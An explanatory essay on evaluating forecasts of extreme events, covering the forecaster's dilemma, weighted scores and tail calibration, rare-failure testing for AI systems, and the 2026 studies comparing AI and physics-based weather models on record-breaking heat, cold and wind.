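In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show that judging forecasts only after extreme events can make good forecasters look bad and reward those who exaggerate. They illustrate this public habit with the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each over the earthquake. The scientists were later acquitted.

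A small example shows why. Let an outcome, such as the height of a storm surge relative to its average, be the sum of a signal that the forecaster can see and noise that nobody can. Both are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An ideal forecaster always issues a bell curve centred on the signal. Now look back at only the occasions when the outcome was 3. On those occasions,

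average forecast centre = outcome × signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance) = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

The ideal forecaster seems to have predicted only half the surge. A rival who adds 1.5 to every forecast appears unbiased on these occasions, with a mean squared error of 0.5 compared with the ideal forecaster's 2.75. Over all occasions, the rival does much worse, with a mean squared error of 3.25 compared with the ideal forecaster's 1.

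Selecting by the forecast avoids this problem. If an evaluator selects all the occasions when the ideal forecast was centred on 1.5, the outcomes average 1.5.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with a weaker signal, which supplied a third of the variance, and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, about ten times the ideal forecaster's 0.67. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12. With a strong enough signal, the ideal forecaster had the lower error on the extreme cases too. The bias from scoring only extreme cases is therefore worst for events that are hard to predict, which probably include many rare AI failures.

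Forecasters who know about this selection can exploit it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, after which its managers ask whether the sales forecast was good. If they ask only on such days, the forecaster gains by exaggerating the chance of high demand, because nobody checks the forecasts for ordinary days.

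### What a review of AI failures can establish

If an AI system gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence each and 950 are right, it is perfectly calibrated on that set. But a reviewer who looks only at the 50 wrong answers will see that the system was 95% confident in every one. That reviewer would prefer a system that gave every answer 60% confidence, even though it would be underconfident by 35 percentage points on the full set.

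This is another reason to define strata before the outcome is known. The evaluator may select cases by language, task, date or stated confidence, but never by the outcome. This rule conflicts with a suggestion in the working group's guide that forecasts can be divided by observed intensity. Such a division can describe what happened in severe weather, but it can't show whether the forecasts were calibrated.

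The hit rate also counts only occasions when the event occurred, so it should be reported with the false-alarm ratio. Bewley and colleagues found that warnings of the most damaging tornadoes had met the service's goal for advance notice since 2008, although the average for all tornadoes had missed it since 2011. But surveyors rate a tornado's strength from the damage it leaves, and a false alarm has no such rating, so a service could improve its figure for severe tornadoes just by warning more often.

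AI developers can select cases by outcome without meaning to. Users are more likely to report a wrong answer than a right one, so a file of complaints resembles the file of 50 failures. A developer who lowers a system's confidence until it looks reasonable for the complaints may make the system badly underconfident overall.

Incident reviews are still useful for finding causes. If reviewers notice that many failures involve recently amended laws, the developer can make questions about such laws a stratum and test the system on new questions of that kind, counting both right and wrong answers. A review can also refute a stated probability of zero, since a single failure contradicts it.

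The number of incidents is informative if the developer also knows how many answers the system gave and how confident it was in them. A well-calibrated system that gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence should make about 50 errors, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the errors are independent. Ninety errors would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

### Weighting the score towards extremes

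Evaluators can emphasise extreme events without selecting by outcome. One way is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which multiplies the Brier score at each threshold z by a weight w(z) before adding them up:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. A weight of 1 everywhere gives the ordinary CRPS.

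To focus on rain above 50 mm, the evaluator sets the weight to 1 for thresholds above 50 mm and to 0 for those below. This is equivalent to replacing every amount under 50 mm, in both the forecast and the outcome, with 50 mm and then calculating the ordinary CRPS. The weight depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, so dry days still count, and a forecaster who gave a high chance of rain above 50 mm on a dry day gets a worse score.

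Suppose 60 mm of rain falls on 5 days out of 100 and less than 50 mm falls on each of the others. Every day, one forecaster gives a 5% chance of 60 mm and an alarmist gives 50%. For each of the 10 mm between 50 and 60, the score adds the squared difference between the probability and the outcome.

| Forecaster | Score on a flood day | Score on a dry day | Average over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
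| Always 5% | 9.025 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| Always 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Looking only at the flood days, the alarmist wins. Over all 100 days, the honest forecaster wins easily.

The threshold-weighted CRPS also restored the correct order in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. The table adds a third forecaster, who ignored the signal and always issued the long-run distribution:

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, largest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
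|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The weighted score barely separates the first two forecasters, because most of the information that distinguishes them lies below the threshold. Weighting makes a score more relevant to extremes without adding evidence about them. Lerch and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulated significance tests. When one of two competing forecasts was the true distribution and the threshold was extreme, the ordinary logarithmic score was much better than the weighted scores at identifying the true forecast.

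Another method scores only the part of the forecast above the threshold, and only when the outcome exceeds it. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*, explain that such a score assesses how severe the forecaster expected an extreme event to be but ignores how likely the forecaster thought it was. They recommend threshold weighting or a closely related method instead.

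### Tail calibration

Even a weighted score can miss a fault in the tail, the part of a forecast that covers extreme outcomes. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that, for any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score as close as you like to that of the true distribution. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) prove that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem. They propose checking the tail's calibration directly, in two steps.

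The first step tests how often extremes occur. The evaluator picks a high threshold t, adds up the forecast probabilities of exceeding it over all occasions, and compares the total with the number of times it was exceeded:

occurrence ratio = (number of outcomes above t) / Σ (1 − Fᵢ(t)).

If the forecast probabilities of more than 15 mm of rain add up to 50 and such rain falls 80 times, the ratio of observed to expected events is 1.6. This means the forecasts gave heavy rain too low a probability.

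The second step tests severity, using only the outcomes above the threshold. For each of them, the evaluator calculates

zᵢ = (Fᵢ(yᵢ) − Fᵢ(t)) / (1 − Fᵢ(t)).

The value z is the probability that the forecast gave to a smaller outcome, given that the threshold was exceeded. Suppose the threshold is 15 mm of rain, a forecast gave a 2% chance of more than 15 mm and a 0.5% chance of more than 25 mm, and exactly 25 mm fell. Then z = (0.995 − 0.98)/0.02 = 0.75. If the forecasts are good, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a quarter of them exceed 0.75. If half of them do, the heaviest rain is more severe than the forecasts implied.

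The severity step selects cases by outcome, but this does not penalize an ideal forecaster, because the formula also restricts the forecast to outcomes above the threshold. A forecaster whose probabilities of heavy rain were all ten times too low would still pass this step, as long as the relative chances of 20 mm and 30 mm were right. The occurrence step would detect that error. If a forecaster instead predicts the right number of extremes overall but expects them on the wrong days, the occurrence ratio is 1, and the severity step detects the error.

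Allen and colleagues applied both steps to 81,548 one-day rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. The original forecasts came from an ensemble of 51 computer simulations, which assigns zero probability to more rain than its wettest simulation predicts. Similarly, an AI confidence score based on 20 repeated answers can't express a chance of error between 0 and 5%. Two statistical corrections turned the ensemble into smooth distributions, one logistic and the other from a family designed for extremes.

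Both corrections produced much better overall calibration than the original ensemble. The logistic version's CRPS was also about 1% better than the other's, so an evaluator using the standard checks would have chosen it. But its tail was much too light, so it badly underestimated extreme rain. The version designed for extremes did far better in the tail. At 15 mm, which only about one observation in 200 exceeds, it passed the severity test but narrowly failed the occurrence test at the usual 5% level. These tests also assumed that the cases were independent, but rain at neighbouring stations is not independent.

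The evaluator can repeat both steps within groups of cases. In a simulation by Allen and colleagues, a forecaster who always issued the long-run distribution passed the tail check over all cases but failed it when they grouped the cases by information available beforehand. Good overall tail calibration, like good ordinary calibration, can hide errors that cancel out across groups.

### Training forecasts to get extremes right

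If ordinary training gets the probabilities of extreme events wrong, a developer can add a penalty for those errors during training. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested this on three-day wind forecasts for 124 stations in the UK. They trained the models on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months. They counted winds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme, and about 2.5% of the training observations exceeded that speed.

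Wessel and colleagues compared three kinds of model: a simple statistical formula, a neural network that sets the centre and width of a bell curve cut off at zero, and a generative network that produces a sample of possible wind speeds. All three had poor tail calibration after training on the CRPS alone. The team then added a penalty to the CRPS, using either a direct measure of tail miscalibration that combines occurrence and severity or the threshold-weighted CRPS. The table shows the change in each error, so negative numbers are improvements.

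| Model and penalty | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, tail miscalibration | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| Formula, weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network, tail miscalibration | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Neural network, weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative network, tail miscalibration | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| Generative network, weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

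The 187% deterioration in the formula's overall calibration is large partly because that calibration was good to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration deteriorated. Still, the direct penalty made forecasts of ordinary winds worse in all three models. The weighted CRPS brought most of the benefit with much less deterioration, and for the neural network it was better on both kinds of calibration. A developer would need a strong reason to choose the direct penalty on this evidence, which covers one variable, one country and a fairly moderate threshold.

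Wessel and colleagues trained the neural network 100 times without a penalty, using the same data and changing only the random elements of training. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some had reasonably calibrated tails and others had severely miscalibrated ones. An AI developer who finds that one version's tail is well calibrated therefore has little assurance that the next version's will be, even if the two versions' overall scores match.

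### How many trials a rare failure needs

All these methods need examples of the rare event. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study stronger winds but didn't have enough data. For AI failures, a developer may have no examples at all.

Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out higher rates at 95% confidence, but 1 in 1,000 remains possible. For any large number of clean trials n, the upper limit is about

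3 / n.

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a system that answers a million questions a day would fail about 1,000 times daily. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 1 in a million, the developer would need three million trials without a failure.

Checking whether a stated failure probability is accurate takes more trials than showing that failures are rare. Estimating a rate to within about 20% of its value, at 95% confidence, requires observing around 100 failures. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that means about 100,000 trials.

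*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a way around these numbers. It uses how often a particular question produces an unwanted answer when asked repeatedly. This rate may be negligible for most questions but much higher for a few. From a test of 1,000 questions, the method measures how the rate rises between the riskiest 1% and the riskiest 0.1%. It then extends the trend to the riskiest 0.001%, the level that one question in a deployment of 100,000 would be expected to reach. The forecasts were accurate for several behaviours, including giving out dangerous chemical information, at scales orders of magnitude larger than the test. The extrapolation depends on users asking the same mix of questions as in the test and on the trend continuing, so distribution shift can undermine it.

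Another approach is to search for failures deliberately and then correct for the search. Suppose a developer makes a risky type of input 1,000 times more common in the test than in use, and finds 50 failures in 10,000 trials, all on that type. The developer counts each failure as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated rate in use is 0.05 in 10,000, or 1 in 200,000. Without this correction, the 50 failures would show that the system can fail but not how often it will. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between finding a failure and estimating its probability, and develops a method for sampling rare events through a model's internal activity. The correction requires knowing how common the risky inputs are in use, which can change after release.

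### Borrowing cases from similar places and tasks

Meteorologists often get more examples of extremes by combining places with similar weather. Wessel and colleagues sorted their 124 stations into four groups by the distribution of their winds and fitted the simple formula once per group. A storm that hit one station helped improve forecasts for others in its group that had not yet had one. This assumes that the same formula relates forecasts to outcomes throughout a group, including in the tail. If it doesn't, pooling can hide local failures, as it did on the two islands. Attempts to learn from a neighbour's records in the dispute over AI models and record-breaking weather rely on the same assumption.

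AI developers can combine similar tasks in the same way. Ten tasks with 300 trials each and no failures provide 3,000 trials without a failure, which limits the average failure rate to about 1 in 1,000. That limit applies to each task only if they all have the same rate. The 300 trials for a single task limit its rate only to about 1 in 100. If one task failed that often and the other nine never failed, the whole test would still have a 5% chance of showing no failures.

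The trials must also be independent. If the 3,000 trials are 300 questions, each reworded ten times, and the system handles every version of a question alike, they provide no more evidence than 300 trials. The limit for the pooled test is then also 1 in 100.

If no task fails badly in testing, the developer can't use the number of severe failures to judge whether the tasks are similar enough to combine, because it is zero for all of them. The developer can compare the tasks on milder, more common errors, much as Wessel and colleagues grouped stations by their whole range of winds. But two tasks with the same rate of small errors may still differ in how often they fail badly.

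## AI weather models on record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting offers a direct test of how learned systems perform beyond their training data. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, and every year some places have a day more extreme than any in the training data for those places. In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI models forecast such days worse than a leading physics-based model. In October, two other teams reported nearly the opposite for newer AI models. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams used different kinds of forecast, different scores and different estimates of what the weather had been.

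### How the two kinds of model work

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air moves, warms and cools. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past weather. Its developers give it the state of the atmosphere at one moment and adjust it until its prediction for some hours later comes close to what happened. To forecast several days ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next starting point and repeats the process. An AI forecast takes minutes on a single processor, while a physics-based forecast needs a supercomputer. Most AI models still start from a physics-based system's estimate of the current weather.

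Most of the training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF makes it by combining old observations with a fixed version of its physics-based model.

### What a local record shows

Zhang and colleagues found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month at each point on a global grid. They counted any later value beyond these as a record.

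They had considered a broader definition of unfamiliar weather. It treats each state of the atmosphere as a point in a space with one dimension per variable. A new state is unfamiliar if it lies outside the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training data. With many variables, almost every new day lies outside this shape, and computing the shape takes too much processing. A record is a stricter and simpler sign, because at least one variable has gone outside its past range at that location.

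Even so, record-breaking weather can be familiar to a model. London first reached 40°C in 2022, but a model trained on global data has many examples of that temperature from elsewhere. A day in March can break the March record with a temperature that is ordinary in May. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicted Dubai's record rain in 2024 well, perhaps because it resembled past extremes in other regions. Conversely, a combination of wind, pressure and humidity can be new to a model even if none of them breaks a record.

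### The evidence that AI models cannot extrapolate

Zhang and colleagues tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three of the models whose regional errors Masi and Balestriero compared. They also tested the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from the weather estimates available to forecasters at the time. All of these models are deterministic, so they give a single value and no probability. Zhang and colleagues compared them with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast.

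The main test year was 2020, with 2018 as a check. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Records were counted separately for each of 244,450 grid cells, twice a day. One heatwave can set records in thousands of neighbouring cells, so the number of independent events was far smaller.

Over all days, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three AI models did better than HRES on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was greatest in forecasts a few days ahead and smaller beyond five days. The AI models also forecast too few records. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, while HRES's errors grew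 much less.

The proposed explanation is that AI models extrapolate poorly beyond their training data. The equations in a physics-based model apply at 45°C just as they do at 35°C. A neural network is fitted only to its training data, and two networks that fit the same data almost perfectly can behave in arbitrary and very different ways outside that range, as Zhang and colleagues illustrated in a talk in May 2026. Sebastian Engelke, one of the study's leaders, said in Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range of this dataset". The team suspects that the models' forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. If a model could not forecast temperatures above the old record, its underestimate would grow by one degree for each additional degree by which the record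 was broken.

Several details support this reading:

- The AI models were too cool on hot records and too warm on cold ones, so a general tendency to forecast warm or cold cannot explain the errors.
- The pattern appeared in different models, seasons and climates, although different weather causes heat records in the tropics and in Siberia.
- HRES faced the same selection of record days without showing the same growth in error.
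- ERA5's estimates, from which the standard AI models started, use observations from up to nine hours after the nominal start of the forecast. HRES's starting estimates use only three hours, so the AI models had a head start.
- The data used to fine-tune the operational version of GraphCast included 2018 and 2020, and it still lost to HRES.

Judging forecasts only after extreme events introduces a bias called the forecaster's dilemma. To avoid it, the team ran a second comparison using cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again did better. It also did better on curves showing the trade-off between missed records and false alarms.

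### Heat records in 2022

A forecast of the mean temperature can hide the risk of a record. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 42°C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 36°C, and the old record is 40°C. The mean is 37.8°C, so a model that forecasts the mean predicts no record, even though it may have estimated the risk perfectly. GraphCast and its rivals were trained to minimise average error, which pushes their forecasts towards the middle of the possible outcomes. An ensemble produces a range of forecasts, so it can report the 30% chance of a record.

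Jakob Wessel, who also led the study of UK winds, therefore compared AI ensembles with a physics-based ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tests their forecasts of heat over land throughout 2022. The AI ensembles are WeatherNext 2, with 64 members, and WeatherGen, the operational version of a model called GenCast, with 56. The physics-based ensemble, from ECMWF, has 50 members.

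Weather services rarely issue a raw ensemble, so the team also tested a corrected version. For each grid cell and lead time, they used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to fit a formula that turns the ensemble's mean and spread into a bell curve. Records were temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum for the cell, month and hour. The skill scores below measure the reduction in Brier score relative to the raw physics ensemble.

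| Forecast | Brier skill on records, 72 hours ahead | Observed records ÷ forecast records | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Physics ensemble, raw | 0 (reference) | 1.48 | 39–45% |

The third column is the occurrence ratio from tail calibration. For every 100 records that occurred, WeatherNext 2's probabilities added up to about 103, the raw physics ensemble's to 68, and the corrected ensemble's to 139. WeatherNext 2 was also well calibrated for the severity of extreme heat.

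The corrected ensemble is the fairer comparison. The figures in the table imply that WeatherNext 2's Brier score was about 12% better than the corrected ensemble's, half its margin over the raw ensemble. The correction was simple, and a weather service's full procedure might work better. The last column is weaker evidence because it counts only days when a record occurred. The corrected ensemble does well there partly because it forecasts too many records.

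About four and a half days before the heat in London on 19 July 2022, for example, all the systems gave similar forecasts. The physics ensemble then settled on temperatures that were too low, and at both 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member forecast a lower temperature than the one that occurred. WeatherGen in particular kept a substantial probability near the true value. In Brussels, though, the AI systems at first forecast too much heat, and one heatwave is little evidence of which system is better in general.

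### Deeper records, cold and wind

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, asked whether the advantage of AI ensembles lasts as the weather moves further past the old record. They measured a record's depth relative to how much the extreme for that month usually varies:

depth = (new value − old record) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the month's highest value from year to year. For cold, the signs reverse and s comes from the lowest values. If the July record is 40°C and s is 1.5°C, a temperature of 43°C has a depth of 2.

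The team compared four AI ensembles (WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini) with the physics ensemble for 2022, using forecasts two to ten days ahead on a coarse 1.5-degree grid. They defined records against a 1979 to 2021 baseline, so every record in the test was outside the local range of all the models' training years. Their main score was the threshold-weighted CRPS over all days, with the threshold set at the old record or a more extreme value.

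For heat two days ahead, the four AI ensembles improved on the physics ensemble by 18% to 34% at the old record and by 55% to 62% at a depth of 2. Ten days ahead, they improved on it by 2% to 10% at the old record and by 26% to 46% at a depth of 2. For cold, the AI ensembles were 34% to 41% better at the old record two days ahead, and they remained better at greater depths with one small exception.

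The AI ensembles did less well on wind. Two days ahead, three of them were 16% to 19% better than the physics ensemble at the old record, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was 29% worse. The gains shrank as depth and lead time increased. Ten days ahead and at a depth of 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both about 5% worse than the physics ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 was 21% worse when judged only on the probability of such winds. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout.

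The growing advantage for heat is weak evidence that the AI ensembles extrapolate well. At a depth of 2 there were only 28 cases in the year, counting each grid cell and time separately, and some of them belonged to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble also forecast heat this extreme more than eight times as often as it occurred, which made the AI ensembles look better by comparison.

Van Velthoven and colleagues found that, two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the old heat record came from days when no record occurred. Avoiding false alarms makes a forecaster more useful, but it is a different skill from predicting an unprecedented temperature when it comes. On the days that did break the record, the CRPS of WeatherNext 2's whole temperature forecast was 3% worse than the physics ensemble's, and at a depth of 2 it was 18% worse. These last two figures are subject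 to the forecaster's dilemma, so they don't show that WeatherNext 2 was the worse forecaster.

Forecasts of extreme cold provide better evidence of successful extrapolation. There were 203 cases at a depth of 2. In forecasts made two days ahead, all four AI ensembles reduced the part of the score that came from cases where the extreme cold occurred. On those cases, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS was about half the physics ensemble's.

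### Selecting days by their outcome

The growth of errors with the record margin was central to the extrapolation argument. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that even a perfect mean forecast is too low on average when an evaluator keeps only outcomes above a threshold, because the mean also reflects the lower outcomes that the evaluator discarded. They also prove that, for any given forecast situation, the average shortfall never shrinks as the threshold rises.

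In the storm-surge example, the ideal forecast fell short by a fixed share of the outcome, equal to the noise's share of the variance. If noise accounts for a third of the variance in temperature, a perfect mean forecast is on average 2°C too low when the temperature is 6°C above normal and 3°C too low when it is 9°C above normal. The error grows linearly even when the forecasts have no cap.

This weakens the argument for a cap, but it doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors on the same days. Suppose HRES were a random draw from the same distribution whose mean the AI model forecasts. On record days, it would fall short by the same amount as the AI model on average, and its mean squared error would be larger because of its random scatter. It would predict more of the records, since some draws would exceed the threshold, but it would also give more false alarms.

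Wessel and colleagues attribute HRES's small errors on records to its being a single simulation, which isn't pulled towards the mean. By the reasoning above, that can't be the whole explanation. Their results suggest another factor, because HRES was hotter than the physics ensemble's mean in over 80% of record cases, whereas a random draw would be hotter in only about half. HRES may have had better information from its finer grid, a tendency to forecast too much heat, or an advantage from the data used to check it.

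Zhang has since helped to test the effect of the scoring method. He is a co-author of the nearest thing to an answer from the original team, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which also appeared in October. It kept the 1979–2017 definition of a record, moved the test to 2022, and checked HRES and three operational AI models against the same data. The results for heat records, pooled over forecasts one to ten days ahead, were:

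| Model | Records missed | False-alarm ratio | Records forecast ÷ records observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred. It forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, while the AI models still forecast far too few. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the days with records, HRES generally beat the AI models, as it had in April. When they used a squared error that emphasizes values beyond the record but also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times.

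The second score is biased too, because it favors cautious models. The penalty is 1 if the forecast is 1°C below the record and the temperature turns out 1°C above it, but 3 if the forecast is 1°C above the record and the temperature turns out 1°C below it. A score like this would be a poor choice for a city where missing a heatwave kills more people than a false alarm does.

The team then recalibrated every model's forecasts and found that all four contained roughly the same information about records, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind, and that most of the differences between the models came from miscalibration. They fitted the recalibration to the same year they scored, so a forecaster recalibrating in advance would do less well. Still, the result substantially revises the April paper's conclusion, and the team includes that paper's first author. They write that HRES's lead on records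 "appears to be specific to" the score calculated only on days with records.

### The dataset taken as the truth

Weather observations don't cover every grid cell, so evaluators check global forecasts against an estimate of the weather, such as ERA5 or the HRES analysis. The HRES analysis is ECMWF's estimate of the current weather, from which HRES starts its forecasts. It has a grid spacing of about 9 km, compared with 31 km for ERA5, and comes from a newer version of the physics-based model.

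ERA5 and the HRES analysis often disagree about records. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Both counts take the old maximum from ERA5, because the HRES analysis has no comparable history. If the HRES analysis is usually a degree warmer than ERA5 in some mountain valley, an ordinary hot day there can be counted as a record, and a real record can be missed where it is cooler. The heatwave in India and Pakistan in March 2022 is clear in ERA5 but weak in the HRES analysis.

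An AI model learns the peculiarities of its training data. Google fine-tuned WeatherNext 2 on the HRES analysis, so the model can reproduce local peculiarities of that analysis. If it is scored against the same analysis, it can get credit for forecasting records that result from them. A language model has a similar advantage when the same people write its training examples and the answer key for its test.

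In April, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice in their main test. They checked each standard AI model against ERA5 and checked HRES against its own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on their coarser grid, using 1979–2019 as the baseline for records, but checked every model against both datasets. The table gives root mean square errors for two-day forecasts of records identified in ERA5.

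| Model | Heat, checked against ERA5 | Heat, checked against HRES analysis | Wind, checked against ERA5 | Wind, checked against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For record heat, HRES ranked last by a wide margin when scored against ERA5, but first by a wide margin when the same forecasts for the same days were scored against its own analysis. The ranking also reversed for cold records. When each model is scored against its own dataset, as in April, the error is 0.87°C for HRES and 1.42°C for GraphCast.

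April's additional checks have the same problem. The operational AI models did share a dataset with HRES, but it was the HRES analysis, which probably favours HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues also looked only at heat records that both GraphCast and HRES had forecast, which avoids selecting by outcome. GraphCast did better when scored against ERA5, and HRES did better when scored against its own analysis.

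The wind results are harder to dismiss, because HRES had smaller errors on wind records whichever dataset served as the truth. But on the wind records that HRES and an AI model both forecast, the AI models did better against ERA5. Some of the AI models' larger errors on wind records therefore probably come from forecasting a mean, which smooths out sharp peaks. The rest could be a failure to extrapolate, but the experiment can't separate the two.

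The October results for ensembles also depend on the dataset used to check the forecasts. WeatherNext 2's 24% advantage on heat records, at a lead time of 72 hours, is measured against the HRES analysis. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble did better at 72 hours but worse at 84 hours. Forecasts in this test started at midnight universal time, so in most land areas the 72-hour forecasts were for nighttime and the 84-hour forecasts were for daytime. In contrast, an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat the physics ensemble against ERA5 but came last against the HRES analysis.

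Weather stations provide a more independent check because the developers did not train these AI models directly on station readings, although both datasets incorporate them. Wessel and colleagues checked forecasts at 5,778 stations, defining records by each station's own history. For heat records, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. This is the best evidence that the advantage on heat is real, although at 72 hours it is less than half the 24% figure. The comparison is also with the raw ensemble.

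### Newer models and newer data

Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models than the October studies did. They had already circulated their results in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. WeatherNext 2 differs from GraphCast in its design, its ensemble output, its training data up to 2021 and its fine-tuning on the HRES analysis, so its better results can't be credited to any one of these differences.

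The later training data also complicate the claim that WeatherNext 2 successfully forecast weather more extreme than any in its training data. Wessel and colleagues counted anything above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, so a 2022 temperature could count as one even if WeatherNext 2 had trained on a hotter day in the same place in 2019. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using a 1979–2021 baseline. In their test, even GenCast-mini, whose training data ended in 2018, beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at the old record when checked against ERA5. So an AI ensemble doesn't need the most recent data to do well on temperature records, at least when its forecasts are checked against the dataset it trained on.

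Dumé reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (June 2026) that Zhang and Engelke were running their own tests of ensembles and suspected that ensembles would face similar limits. The October results count against that suspicion for temperature, and less clearly for wind. AI models may still be limited in how far they can extrapolate, but Wessel and colleagues conclude that any such limits did not make the models' probabilities for record heat worse than the physics ensemble's.

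### Limits of the tests

All three October papers relied mainly on weather from 2022. A single year has only a few major heatwaves, and Wessel and colleagues warn that individual events strongly affected their regional results. In Australia and the southern middle latitudes, for instance, WeatherGen's advantage on heat records was only 1% to 2%.

The tests covered temperature near the ground and, in some cases, wind. None included rain, even though floods make accurate rain probabilities especially valuable. Zhang and colleagues left rain out because ERA5's rain data have large regional biases. The wind values were for fixed times of day, so they missed gusts, and the 1.5-degree grid used by Van Velthoven and colleagues smoothed out local peaks. ECMWF has increased the resolution of its physics ensemble since 2022.

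The summer of 2026 could provide a newer test. According to ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026), it was western Europe's warmest on record, and a heatwave in late June broke all-time temperature records in several central and northern European countries. An all-time record is a better marker of unfamiliar weather than a monthly one because it exceeds every temperature previously recorded at that place, in any season. A fair test would need archived ensemble forecasts from both kinds of system and would have to include days when a forecast record didn't happen.

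## Correcting confidence when conditions or models change

Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics ensemble's heat forecasts with a version of what meteorologists call post-processing and AI researchers call recalibration. Weather services compare a computer model's past output with what happened, then use the errors to adjust its next forecast. The US National Weather Service has done this since 1968, according to *Towards implementing artificial intelligence post-processing in weather and climate* (Haupt, Chapman and colleagues, 2021). A correction learned from past errors works only while the errors stay similar, but both the weather and the models change.

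### Model output statistics and ensemble regression

The method that the Weather Service adopted is called model output statistics. A meteorologist collects a model's past forecasts for a place, together with the weather that followed, and fits a formula such as

corrected temperature = a + b × (model's temperature).

Suppose a station lies in a valley that the model's grid is too coarse to represent, and is usually 2°C colder than the model computes. Then a will be about −2 and b about 1. The formula can also include humidity or wind, or give a probability of rain, as in the automated forecasts that Sangster and Manker checked.

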